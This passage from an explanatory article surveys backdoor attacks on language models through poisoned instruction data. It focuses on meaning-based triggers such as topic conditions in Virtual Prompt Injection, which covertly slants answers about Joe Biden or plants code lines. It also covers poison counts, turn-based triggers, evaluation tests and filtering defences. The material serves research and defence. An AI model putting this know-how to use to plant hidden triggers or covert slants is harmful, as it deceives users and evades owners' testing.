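# Backdoors in language models that are triggered by meaning rather than by fixed words

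## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only on inputs they chose. On all other inputs the model answers normally, so its owner can test it at length and find nothing wrong. The feature of the input that activates a backdoor is its trigger, and the misbehaviour that follows is its payload. In the simplest case the trigger is a specific string, such as a rare word (a fixed-token trigger). More recent work replaces the string with a semantic condition, which depends on what the query means or asks for and can be met by many different wordings. Both kinds of backdoor get into a model through poisoned training data, but the fixed-token kind is easier to understand.

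### Instruction tuning and where its data comes from

During pretraining, the developer of a language model trains a neural network on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, adjusting the network's weights until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well. The resulting model does little besides continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. The model then responds in the same manner to instructions that were not in the data.

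OpenAI hired people to supply the pairs for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a team of about 40 contractors, found through Upwork and ScaleAI, wrote the example responses and compared the model's outputs. Such work is expensive and slow, and *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) gives this as one reason why text written by other models has done so well in the later stages of training.

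*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, documents a recent training data mixture in full. The smaller of its two reasoning models trained on 2,268,468 examples at this stage. About 83,000 of the prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot, and 6,800 came from OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers. Two models from other developers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the responses.

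Developers also reuse each other's datasets. Motif 3's fine-tuning data came mainly from Nvidia's public Nemotron datasets, according to *Motif 3* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI affects the models that train on it, reused an Olmo 3 mixture of 2.1 million examples, 302,406 of them from WildChat. A bad example in a popular dataset can therefore end up in models whose developers have never dealt with its author.

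Developers clean their training data. For example, the Olmo 3 team removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or heavy repetition, and ran code against test cases. These steps check quality, so a fluent, complete, slightly slanted answer to a chat question would probably pass them. Rewriting the responses may protect better, although nobody intended it as a defence. When DeepSeek R1 wrote new answers to the WildChat prompts, those answers replaced any that an attacker had tampered with, and only the prompts remained from the original data.

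### Planting a backdoor with one rare word

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a company has collected 10,000 training pairs to teach a model to judge film reviews. Each pair consists of an instruction, which contains a review and asks whether it is positive or negative, and a response, which is the correct word. One contributor is an attacker who wants the model to answer "negative" whenever a review contains the string "cf". *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses this string as its standard illustration.

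The attacker takes 50 positive reviews, adds "cf" to each, changes the response from "positive" to "negative", and hands them in with the rest. The company then trains on the mixture exactly as it would have done anyway. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, so as to reduce the loss L, a number that measures how far the model's responses lie from those in the data. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the trained weights minimise the average of

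L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x\*; θ), y_b)

where f is the model, x a clean input with its right answer y, x\* an input with the trigger in it, and y_b the answer that the attacker has chosen.

Apart from "cf", the 50 poisoned reviews look like thousands of others labelled "positive". Shifting the weights towards "negative" for all such reviews would raise the loss on those thousands. Making the answer depend on "cf" instead lowers the loss on the poisoned reviews (the second term) without raising it on the clean ones (the first), because the string hardly occurs in the clean reviews. The trained model therefore judges reviews correctly unless they contain "cf".

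*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) provides some evidence of this dependence inside trained models. Lyu examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the words of an input against one another. In backdoored models, attention in certain components shifted from the words that carried the sentiment to the trigger.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing any responses. In this "clean-label" variant, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose right answer is already the one they want, and the model learns the correlation between the two. A person reading through the data will find no wrong answers. However, clean-label attacks generally need a higher share of poisoned examples than attacks that change the answers, as Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) explain in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language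 Models*. In their experiments, they poisoned around 5% of one class of reviews for clean-label attacks and at most 0.5% for attacks that changed the answers. They add that where a crowd of paid workers writes the data, a single hostile worker might supply enough poisoned examples.

### Two demands on one model, and how to measure them

The attacker wants the same set of weights to produce normal output on clean inputs and the payload on triggered ones. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors in image classifiers, formalizes this as two conditions. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input x has the trigger and 0 if it does not. First, the model's accuracy on the user's own validation data must reach a\*, the level below which the user would reject it. Second, wherever P(x) = 1, the model must give the output that the attacker has assigned to x, which differs from what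 an honestly trained model would give. The user's validation data contains no triggers, so it tests only the first condition. P can be any yes-or-no property of the input, including one that depends on the meaning of a query.

Three rates measure how well an attack meets these demands. The counts below are invented and continue the film review example. All the test reviews are positive, so the answer "negative" is always wrong.

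| Inputs | Number | Poisoned (training) or answered "negative" (test) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 10,000 | 50 | Poisoning rate: 0.5% |
| Test reviews with "cf" | 200 | 190 | Attack success rate: 95% |
| Test reviews without "cf" | 1,000 | 20 | False activation rate: 2% |
| Ordinary reviews among these 1,000 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Near-miss reviews among these 1,000 | 100 | 18 | 18% |

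The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. It should be compared with the rate for a model fine-tuned on clean data, which can also give the attacker's answer by mistake. Raghuram and colleagues, who worked mostly with a small model of 80 million parameters, measured a success rate of 99.2% on one set of film reviews after poisoning. The same model, fine-tuned on clean data, gave the attacker's answer to 9.9% of the triggered reviews.

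The false activation rate is the share of inputs outside the trigger condition on which the payload still appears. This average can mislead because the errors may cluster on near-miss prompts, which resemble a triggering input but do not meet the condition (for example, reviews that contain some other odd two-letter string). In the table the rate is only 2%, but 18 of the 20 errors fall on near-miss prompts. A test set with few such prompts would make this backdoor look far more precise than it is.

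### From image patches to whole instructions

The triggers in *BadNets* were visible marks. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image. A rare word can serve the same purpose in text. Across 90 versions of the attack, the error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the marked images. They then trained a detector of American traffic signs to classify stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs, and it did so in about 90% of cases. They also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector made the same mistake on a photograph of it. Inside the detector, they found groups of neurons that were active only when the mark was present.

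An image backdoor can use a pixel in the corner as its trigger, and researchers have tried several substitutes for text. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compared the main ones, which were rare words, a fixed extra sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a style (Biblical English). It also introduced a new trigger, the whole instruction. The attacker leaves all the reviews or forum posts unchanged and rewrites the instruction for about 1% of them. Across four classification datasets, the attack success rate averaged 17% for rare words in the text, 46% for unusual sentence structure and 95% for a rewritten instruction. Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models give more weight to the instruction than to the text it applies to.

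The low figure for rare words needs a caveat, because all of these attacks were clean-label and so lacked the changed answers that make "cf" so effective in the example above. The comparison does show that a trigger need not look odd. A rewritten instruction is an ordinary sentence that suits its task, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

Triggers based on sentence structure or style are less fixed than a string because many different sentences can share them, but they still depend on a text's form rather than its meaning. A whole instruction used as a trigger is still a fixed piece of text. The share of a fixed text needed to set off the backdoor varies. When Raghuram and colleagues used a three-word phrase as the trigger, the success rate fell from 99% to 21% if only the last word was present. Xu and colleagues trained models on instructions encoded as near-random characters and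 found that the first tenth of such a string was enough to keep the success rate high.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, rather than a fixed percentage of the training data. Early work had stated its requirements as percentages. Gu and colleagues reported success with 10% of the training images poisoned, and Xu and colleagues with 1% of the examples. If attacks did require a fixed percentage, large models would be fairly safe, because 1% of a very large dataset is more than most attackers could hope to plant.

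The researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, as developers do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to output gibberish when it saw a fixed string. They measured success by how much the string raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the output, where a rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

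In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of an existing model with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5%. Again, the attack had similar success rates in models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

The instruction-tuning test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The payload was compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse, and the trigger was again a fixed string, this time three invented Latin-looking words. The outcome depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Results were similar for GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. The backdoor rarely activated without the trigger,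 even on prompts with a similar-looking string. The training data probably helped, because for every harmful request with the trigger it included another without the trigger, followed by a refusal. A real attacker could not count on the developer's data containing such closely matched refusals.

The pretraining backdoors did not survive the later stages of training in these experiments, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. An attacker who poisons the instruction data has fewer later stages to worry about. A more important limit for other kinds of triggers is that the near-constant number of poisoned examples comes from experiments with string triggers. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They note in a footnote that the trigger could be a feature of how a prompt is written, so a backdoor might single out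 users from one socio-economic group by their shared phrasing, but they did not test how many poisoned examples that would take.

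## What counts as a semantic condition

Semantic conditions and fixed-token triggers are easy to confuse, and researchers have called several triggers semantic that turn out on inspection to be strings.

### A set of inputs instead of a string

Gu and colleagues' function P, which equals 1 on triggering inputs and 0 elsewhere, covers both kinds of trigger. Let X be the set of all possible inputs. For a string t, P(x) = 1 exactly when x belongs to

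S_t = {x in X : x contains t}

and for a condition C, stated in ordinary language (such as "is a question about coffee"), P(x) = 1 exactly when x belongs to

S_C = {x in X : x satisfies C}

A fixed-token trigger is the special case in which the condition C is "contains the string t". In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) define the triggering inputs more generally, by describing them in words, because nobody could list every question about a politician.

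In the special case, a one-line program can decide whether an input is in S_t by comparing characters. Rewording an input can move it out of S_t without changing its meaning. A condition P is semantic if this cannot happen, that is, if P(x) = P(x′) whenever x and x′ mean the same thing. Whether a text meets a semantic condition can be less clear than whether it contains "cf". People could disagree about whether a question on caffeine headaches is about coffee, for example, so an evaluator needs a human or a model to judge.

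A third set, A, contains the inputs on which the trained model actually produces the payload. The attacker wants A to equal S_C but can convey C only through a finite number of training examples, and many different sets include all the poisoned examples and exclude the clean ones. For example, if every poisoned question about coffee contains the word "coffee", the word fits the data as well as the topic does. The attack success rate estimates the fraction of S_C that lies inside A, and the false activation rate estimates the fraction of inputs outside S_C that do.

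### What the conditions are about

The most studied conditions concern the topic of a query. Yan and colleagues used discussion of Joe Biden, OpenAI and abortion as conditions. They also used requests for Python code, where the condition is a type of task.

A generation condition concerns the form of the answer, whatever its topic. He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!*, tried five: a length limit, a set number of sentences, a set number of paragraphs, writing in French and writing in the active voice.

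Tone is a borderline case. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used emotional styles such as hostile urgency as triggers. Tone is part of how someone asks rather than what they want, and a user can express the same tone in many ways while making the same request. Still, a reader has to understand a message to recognize that its writer is angry. This is less true of a style such as Biblical English, which a reader can recognize from its old-fashioned words and word endings.

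A grammatical trigger can seem semantic because a verb's tense indicates when something happens. In *Tense-based backdoor attacks on large language models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Schram (2024) used the future perfect continuous ("I will have been writing") as a trigger because it is rare. Schram rewrote some training texts in this tense, labelled them "joy", and trained a small classifier to sort texts into six emotions. When 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, the classifier gave the label "joy" to 95.8% of the rewritten test texts that expressed another emotion, and when 1% was poisoned, it did so for all of them. A classifier trained on clean data made the same mistake for 32.4% of these texts.

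The same trigger did worse in a language model. Schram fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 100,000 translations from English into five languages, with a refusal in place of every Italian translation. The poisoned examples instead gave Italian translations, all of sentences in the rare tense. When these examples made up 2% of the data, the model translated 30% of the triggered test sentences into Italian, and at 10% it translated 76.8%. At 10%, however, half of the Italian examples in the training data were translations and half were refusals. The model then refused only about 20% of ordinary requests for Italian, so its behaviour can hardly have still depended on the tense.

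Even where the attack worked, the model may not have learned the tense itself. Schram acknowledges that the future perfect continuous always contains the words "will have been" and says that the model learns this structure as its trigger. When a grammatical category always contains the same string, training a model to respond to it is close to training it on a fixed-token trigger.

Attackers can also combine conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses models whose backdoors require two conditions at once. One backdoor required a question about Harry Potter from a user who writes like an obsessive fan. Another required a question about policy from a user who mentions a federal role. When only one condition was met, the model's expressed views were unremarkable. The researchers taught their own models to require both conditions by including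 near-miss prompts, with ordinary answers, as about half of the backdoor-related training examples.

The boundary was less sharp inside the model than this design might suggest. The study's detection score compares groups of prompts with harmless ones. Prompts about Harry Potter without the obsession scored about six standard deviations above the harmless level, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about five.

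### Triggers that are neither words nor meaning

Some triggers lie outside the user's message altogether. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, made models misbehave from the ninth reply of a conversation onwards, whatever the user had written. If k is the number of the current turn and K the set of turns that the attacker has chosen, the backdoor activates when

k is in K

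and the message plays no part. Nobody tells a chat model the turn number. But the software that formats a conversation puts a marker at the start of each speaker's message, and these markers carry enough information for the model to learn how far the conversation has gone.

Across four open models, the payload (a fixed response) appeared on 98.10% of the target turns, and 99.96% of the other turns stayed normal. Lu and colleagues assumed an attacker who has tampered with the loss code rather than the stored dataset, so a developer could read every training example and find nothing wrong. An auditor who tests only short conversations would also miss the backdoor.

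*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) lists input length as another such trigger. It adds one that appears in the model's own harmless-looking answer earlier in the conversation, so the user's text need not contain a trigger.

A trigger based on turn position can be combined with a condition on content. In a hybrid version of their attack, Lu and colleagues required both a late turn and a message x with h(x) = 1, where h can test for any yes-or-no property. They chose h to test for the string "cf". If h tested for a topic instead, the backdoor would activate only when someone raised that topic late in a long conversation.

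### Two tests

Poisoned examples can be consistent with both a word trigger and a topic trigger, so an evaluator has to test inputs that contain the word or the topic but not both. Two tests do this, and each has an expected result if the trigger is semantic. In the rewording test, the evaluator rephrases a triggering query so that it still meets the condition but no longer contains the usual words, and the payload should still appear. In the near-miss test, the evaluator writes a query that contains the usual words but does not meet the condition, and the payload should not appear. The invented queries below are for a backdoor meant to activate on questions about coffee.

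| Query | About coffee? | Contains "coffee"? | If the model learned the topic | If the model learned the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make better coffee? | Yes | Yes | Payload | Payload |
| How long should the grounds steep in a French press? | Yes | No | Payload | Normal answer |
| Which wood is best for a coffee table? | No | Yes | Normal answer | Payload |
| When did Rome fall? | No | No | Normal answer | Normal answer |

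If an evaluator takes all the triggered inputs from queries like the top one and all the clean inputs from queries like the bottom one, both models get an attack success rate of 100% and a false activation rate of 0%. Only the two middle queries distinguish the models.

Showing that a trigger is semantic requires both tests: the rewording test, which keeps the topic but removes the word, and the near-miss test, which keeps the word but changes the topic. A model might produce the payload when either the word or the topic is present, so that it passes the rewording test but fails the near-miss test. It might also produce the payload only when both are present, and then it fails the rewording test and passes the near-miss test.

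The tests also work for generation conditions. If the condition is that the user wants a short answer, "I only have ten seconds" meets it without any of the usual words, while "Why do people think Napoleon was short?" contains the word "short" but does not meet it.

The success rate on reworded queries means little in isolation. An evaluator should compare it with the rate on the original wording, and both with the rates for a clean model. The rewordings also have to go beyond obvious synonyms, because a model could have learned "coffee", "espresso" and "latte" as three separate strings. Questions about a neighbouring topic such as tea are a weaker kind of near-miss prompt. They test whether the backdoor has spread to hot drinks in general, but they lack the word "coffee" as well as the topic, so a model that has learned only the word will also pass this test.

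A trigger can pass the rewording test without being semantic. The turn-number backdoor passes because wording has no effect on it. But a message that receives the payload at turn nine doesn't receive it at turn one, even though its words and meaning are the same.

### Hard cases

The tests can be applied to verb tense. "By June she'll have been working here for ten years" is in the future perfect continuous but does not contain the string "will have been". "The bridge will have been finished by June" contains the string but is in a different tense. Schram compared rewritten sentences only with ordinary ones, so we can't tell from the thesis whether its models would respond to the tense or the string.

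In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent invent natural-sounding triggers. In one task, the phrase "fast food" makes the model recommend McDonald's. They call this a semantic trigger, but their evidence supports only a fixed-token trigger made of everyday words. Their rules for writing the poisoned examples require the exact phrase and forbid paraphrases, and their test prompts also contain it. They report no results on rewordings, such as "Where can I grab a quick burger?", or on near misses, such as "Can you suggest a fast food processor for onions?", which contains the phrase but isn't about fast food. Everyday words don't make a trigger semantic, though they do help the attacker, because people type them unprompted and a filter for odd-looking text will not catch them.

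Liu and colleagues compared their emotional trigger with older attacks, including the topic conditions of Yan and colleagues. For their version of a topic condition, they put the words "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each instruction they wanted to trigger, whatever the instruction was about. A recipe request with this prefix counts as a triggered input, even though it is a near-miss prompt that has the words without the topic. A real question about the company that makes ChatGPT would count as clean if it lacked the prefix. The high success rates that Liu and colleagues report for this baseline therefore measure a fixed phrase, and their comparison cannot show whether tone makes a better trigger than topic.

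*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, the Composite Backdoor Attack, that scatters several keys across the parts of a prompt and activates only when all of them are present, in any order. This condition depends on strings rather than meaning, even though countless different texts satisfy it. The triggering set is the intersection of the sets of texts that contain each key, S_t₁ ∩ S_t₂ ∩ … Replacing one key with a synonym hardly changes the meaning but prevents activation, while a text on an unrelated topic activates the backdoor if it contains all the keys.

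A trigger defined by a list of alternatives is harder to classify. Suppose that any one of 200 words and names related to coffee activates the backdoor. As the list grows, it covers more of the queries about coffee, and most test queries would not distinguish it from a trigger based on the topic itself. The two differ only on queries that are about coffee but use none of the listed words. Whether a trained model's trigger is semantic is therefore partly a matter of how far the payload extends to wordings that the poisoned data did not contain.

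Some triggers have a meaning of their own that is separate from the meaning of the query. In *AdvBDGen* (2024), the attacker adds text to a prompt, and the backdoor also works if other text with a similar meaning is used instead. The trigger is semantic in that respect, but somebody must still add it to the prompt, whereas a question about coffee meets a coffee condition without any added text.

### Neighbouring ideas

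Prompt injection and jailbreaks both happen while the model is in use. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and words a request to get around the model's refusals. Neither changes the weights. With a backdoor, the attacker's work ends with training, and the payload then reaches users who have done nothing unusual, a point Yan and colleagues stress for their topic conditions.

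Some data poisoning has no condition. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced an attack called AutoPoison, in which the attacker instructs a second language model to answer ordinary questions in a particular way, for example by mentioning McDonald's or by declining to help with a plausible excuse. The attacker then removes that instruction and pairs the answers with the original questions, which are a random sample of a normal dataset. The experiments used models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters and poisoned 1% to 10% of the data. The share of answers that named the brand rose with the poisoning rate.

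In the notation above, AutoPoison's triggering set is X itself. No input falls outside it, so a false activation rate would have no meaning, and an owner who tries enough ordinary prompts has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. AutoPoison therefore poisons a model without creating a backdoor. The poisoned examples do not contain the attacker's request to the second model, so the model trained on them cannot learn that request as a trigger, although *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes it as a trigger that later activates the payload.

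A backdoor can also have a semantic condition without any poisoned training data. OpenAI lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT by writing plain-language instructions that other users cannot read. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that the builder can hide a conditional rule in these instructions. They tested three kinds of condition on six models and five text classification datasets: a particular word, a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and a topic. With the topic condition, for example, the model had to give every news item about world affairs the same sentiment label, regardless of the item's tone.

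The word condition succeeded every time with all six models on a dataset of text messages. The sentence-structure condition succeeded in over 98% of cases on a news dataset with GPT-3.5, and the topic condition came close to 100% on a dataset of encyclopaedia entries.

Zhang and colleagues' topic rule fully meets the definition of a semantic condition given above. Unlike the backdoors in the rest of the literature, it is written in the model's instructions, so the model does not have to infer from examples whether the attacker meant a word or a topic, and deleting the instructions removes the backdoor. The experiments therefore show that these models can apply a topic condition when it is stated, but not that a model would learn the same condition from poisoned examples, which is a harder task.

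A rule hidden in text can have a literal condition rather than a semantic one. *ElasticBack* (2026) places such a rule in the file that tells an AI agent how to use a skill. The rule's condition is a literal match with particular words, chosen so that ordinary requests do not meet it.

Finally, much legitimate behaviour has the same form as a backdoor. A good model answers in French if the user asks for French, and refuses if the user asks for help building a bomb. In both cases, the model behaves differently on a set of inputs defined by their meaning. Developers even plant such behaviour in the same way as attackers, through examples in the instruction data. Yan and colleagues used their own attack method to make a model reason step by step when given a maths problem, which improved its answers.

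So we cannot identify a backdoor from the mechanism alone. We also need to know who chose the behaviour, whether the model's owner knows about it, and whether it serves the user. A model that answers in French on request is behaving as intended. If a request for French also makes it drop its safety rules, it has a backdoor, because the user did not ask for the second effect and the developer did not intend it. An auditor who finds that a model treats one topic differently therefore does not yet have enough evidence to call it an attack.

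### Is "backdoor" the right word?

Researchers have not agreed on a name for backdoors triggered by meaning. *Lethe* uses "triggerless" for attacks conditioned on either meaning or sentence structure. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* contrasts "semantic" triggers with "syntactic" ones, but uses "syntactic" to mean inserted keys, not grammar. Yan and colleagues write in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, targeted poisoning, and that they use "backdoor" loosely because a trigger scenario leads to the misbehaviour.

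The trigger in a typical backdoor attack is something added to the input. For example, inserting "cf" into a film review leaves the rest of the review unchanged. But in a question about Joe Biden's health policy, Biden is central to what the user wants to know.

An evaluator can test a fixed trigger such as "cf" by running a film review through the model with and without it, and attribute any difference in output to the trigger. This doesn't work for a semantic trigger, because removing Biden from a question about his health policy creates a different question with a different answer. The evaluator instead has to give the same query to the poisoned model and a clean one, and compare their answers.

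Gu and colleagues' assumption that the owner's validation data contains no triggers is weaker when the trigger is a semantic condition, because an ordinary set of test questions may well include some about, for example, a famous politician. The attacker must therefore choose a rarer condition or a payload subtle enough for the owner to overlook.

But the objection applies to topics, not to all semantic conditions. A user can ask for an explanation of photosynthesis with or without adding "in two sentences", and can ask politely or angrily. In these cases the evaluator has a matching clean query, just as with "cf". Under the strict usage, a request for a short answer could be a backdoor trigger but a question about Biden could not, even though an attacker might plant both in the same dataset by the same method. The broader use of "backdoor", for any planted behaviour that depends on a condition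 the attacker chooses, covers both and fits Gu and colleagues' definition.

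## Conditions on the topic: Virtual Prompt Injection

Yan and colleagues introduced the topic condition in an attack they named Virtual Prompt Injection. The attacker chooses a condition, such as discussion of Joe Biden, and an instruction, such as to describe Biden negatively. If a user then asks the poisoned model to analyse Biden's health care plan, it answers as though the user had added that instruction. The instruction is a "virtual prompt" because it shapes the answer without being in the input.

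### The definition, and what the data leaves out

Let M be the poisoned model, x a user's query, p the virtual prompt and S_C the set of queries that meet the condition C. The attacker wants

M(x) = the response to x ⊕ p, if x is in S_C

M(x) = the response to x, otherwise

where ⊕ joins two texts. Earlier attacks on text generation had each aimed at one kind of failure, such as a mistranslation or random output. Here the attacker can ask for anything that an instruction can describe. The definition also supplies a yardstick, because an evaluator can compare the poisoned model with a model that really does receive p.

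The poisoned data contains neither the condition nor the virtual prompt. Yan and colleagues left them out for stealth, since anyone who read an example containing the virtual prompt would see its purpose. Including the prompt would also train the model to follow it when it is present, which an instruction-tuned model already does, but the attacker needs the model to follow it when it is absent.

The researchers collected varied queries on the topic, had a stronger model answer them with the virtual prompt attached, and discarded the prompt. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question with a fluent answer that has an unrequested slant.

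During training, the model must learn the condition from the topic that the queries in such pairs share, and the virtual prompt from the consistent way the answers differ from normal ones. As with "cf", the model fits the training data best if it changes its answers only for queries that meet the condition.

Two comparisons support this account. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on slanted answers to queries about Biden, 44.5% of its answers about Biden were negative. With normal answers to the same queries, the figure was 0.5%, so the queries alone do not cause the slant. When they attached the negative instruction to randomly chosen queries, as AutoPoison does, the figure was 10.5%.

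### What happened to Alpaca

The researchers attacked Alpaca 7B, a Stanford model made by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama on about 52,000 examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. In the main experiments, they replaced 1% of these examples, or 520, with poisoned ones whose answers were written by the same OpenAI model. The virtual prompt was milder than the health care example suggests, with instructions only to make the tone subtly more negative (or positive) where appropriate.

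Each topic had 200 new test queries, with a limit on how much wording they could share with the training queries. ChatGPT judged whether each answer was positive, neutral or negative towards the topic. To check that the model still worked normally, GPT-4 rated the quality of its answers to 218 general instructions on a scale of 1 to 10.

The table gives the percentage of answers that had the attacker's chosen tone or, in the last row, a planted line of code. The two right-hand columns are for unpoisoned models that received the instruction as part of the query.

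| Condition and payload | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Clean Alpaca, told openly | text-davinci-003, told openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0 | 44.5 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| OpenAI, negative | 6.0 | 72.0 | 21.0 | 76.5 |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0 | 32.0 | 25.5 | 34.0 |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 98.0 |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5 | 73.0 | 61.5 | 83.5 |
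| Python code, planted line | 0.0 | 39.6 | 6.1 | 95.7 |

In every row, the poisoned model followed the hidden instruction more often than clean Alpaca did when given the same instruction explicitly. A small model follows such side requests poorly, but it can imitate several hundred answers from a model that follows them well.

The negative Biden attack barely changed the quality score on general instructions (5.1 before, 5.0 after), so an owner who ran only that test would not have noticed it. On questions about Biden, the score fell from 7.3 to 5.3, evidently because GPT-4 rated the slanted answers lower. Yan and colleagues read some of these answers and found the bias hard for a person to identify without looking things up.

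The paper suggests that the topics differ because of pretraining. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the pretraining text is full of it, while OpenAI was a fairly new subject whose associations a few hundred examples could override. That may be right, but the table points to a simpler possible explanation. Text-davinci-003 wrote the poisoned answers, and even when explicitly told to be negative, it was negative on only 34% of abortion queries, against 76.5% for OpenAI. If its training answers were slanted about as often, many of the abortion examples did not teach the slant, and the poisoned model's 32% is close to the most it could have learned. Abortion also showed the largest rise of the three topics in the positive direction, from 35.5% to 73%, which would be odd if pretraining had firmly set the model's views on it. Three topics are too few to show which explanation is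 right.

### Neighbouring topics and the Java test

To check whether the attacks had also changed the model's answers on related topics, such as other politicians in the case of Biden, the researchers wrote queries on nine other topics for each target. Each topic had 200 queries of the same types as the target queries. After the Biden attack, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, or three answers, and those about Donald Trump rose from 35.5% to 36%. The OpenAI attack spread somewhat further, raising negative answers about DeepMind, a rival AI company, from 6.2% to 11.5%, the largest change for any neighbouring topic. After the abortion attack, negative answers about euthanasia rose by 2.9 percentage points. The share of negative answers tended to change slightly more for topics more similar to the target.

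In the code experiment, the condition was a request for Python code, and the payload was a harmless line that prints a fixed word, standing in for something malicious. The poisoned examples asked for code from a description, whereas the 164 test problems, from a standard set called HumanEval, gave partly written code to complete. The line still appeared in 39.6% of the answers, so the backdoor carried over to another form of request. The attack did not hurt Alpaca's programming, as the model solved 9.8% of the problems before it and 12.8% after.

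The line appeared in 3.0% of answers to Java questions, which are near-miss prompts because they ask for the same kind of work in another language. The rate was about thirteen times higher for questions that met the condition, so the model had learned a condition narrower than "write code".

The backdoor activated falsely on one in 33 Java requests. Yan and colleagues call this rate negligible, and for the attacker's purposes it probably is. But Java requests are common, and a company testing its model on them could well come across a line of code that nobody asked for. The true rate may also be higher, because the researchers searched only for the exact Python line. Java's usual print command is spelled differently, so they would have missed any answer that translated the payload into Java.

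Java and the neighbouring topics are the weaker kind of near miss, like tea for a coffee trigger. Testing them shows how far the payload spreads, but not whether the word or its meaning triggers it.

### How much poison the attack needs

With 26 poisoned examples (0.05% of the training data), 26% of the answers about Biden were negative. This rose to 40% with 52 examples and only to 44.5% with 520, and it did not increase further with 1,040.

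Yan and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the test queries. Some ask for a plain fact, such as which president Biden served under, and others ask for his achievements. A negative answer to either would be a bad answer, so adding more poisoned data does not make one likely. The result for text-davinci-003 is consistent with this explanation, since that much stronger model reached only 44% when explicitly told to be negative. The maximum attack success rate for a topic condition is therefore well below 100% and depends on the questions, so 44.5% here may be nearly complete success.

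The planted line of code was harder to teach. It began to appear only at about 260 examples, and its frequency levelled off at 1,040. The line may have looked like noise because it had nothing to do with the task and turned up in different places, since the virtual prompt did not specify where in the program it should go.

Since the size of the training set never changed, these results cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their percentage, the question that Souly and colleagues later studied with string triggers. A further experiment suggests that a third quantity matters for topics, namely how much honest data the training set has on the same topic. Only 7 of Alpaca's original examples mention Biden. Yan and colleagues kept the poison at 0.5% of the data and added clean examples about Biden:

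| Clean Biden examples added (share of data) | Negative answers about Biden |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% |

Adding as much clean data as poisoned data halved the effect. The pattern was stronger for Python. Alpaca's data already had 131 Python examples, and with 0.5% of the data poisoned, the injected line appeared in 17.1% of answers. Removing those examples raised the rate to 29.3%, and increasing clean Python examples to 1% of the data lowered it to 1.2%.

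This favours an attacker who picks an obscure topic. Developers already train on plenty of Python and can easily add more, but they can't supply balanced examples on every person, company and dispute that an attacker might target.

### Filtering the data and asking for fairness

The researchers tried two defences. One was quality filtering, in which ChatGPT scored every training example on how well the response answered the instruction, and the developer trained only on examples that scored above a threshold. The method came from AlpaGasus, a project that had used it to train better models on less data. It might also remove poisoned examples, because their responses follow an extra instruction that the example doesn't include, and so they answer the visible instruction less well.

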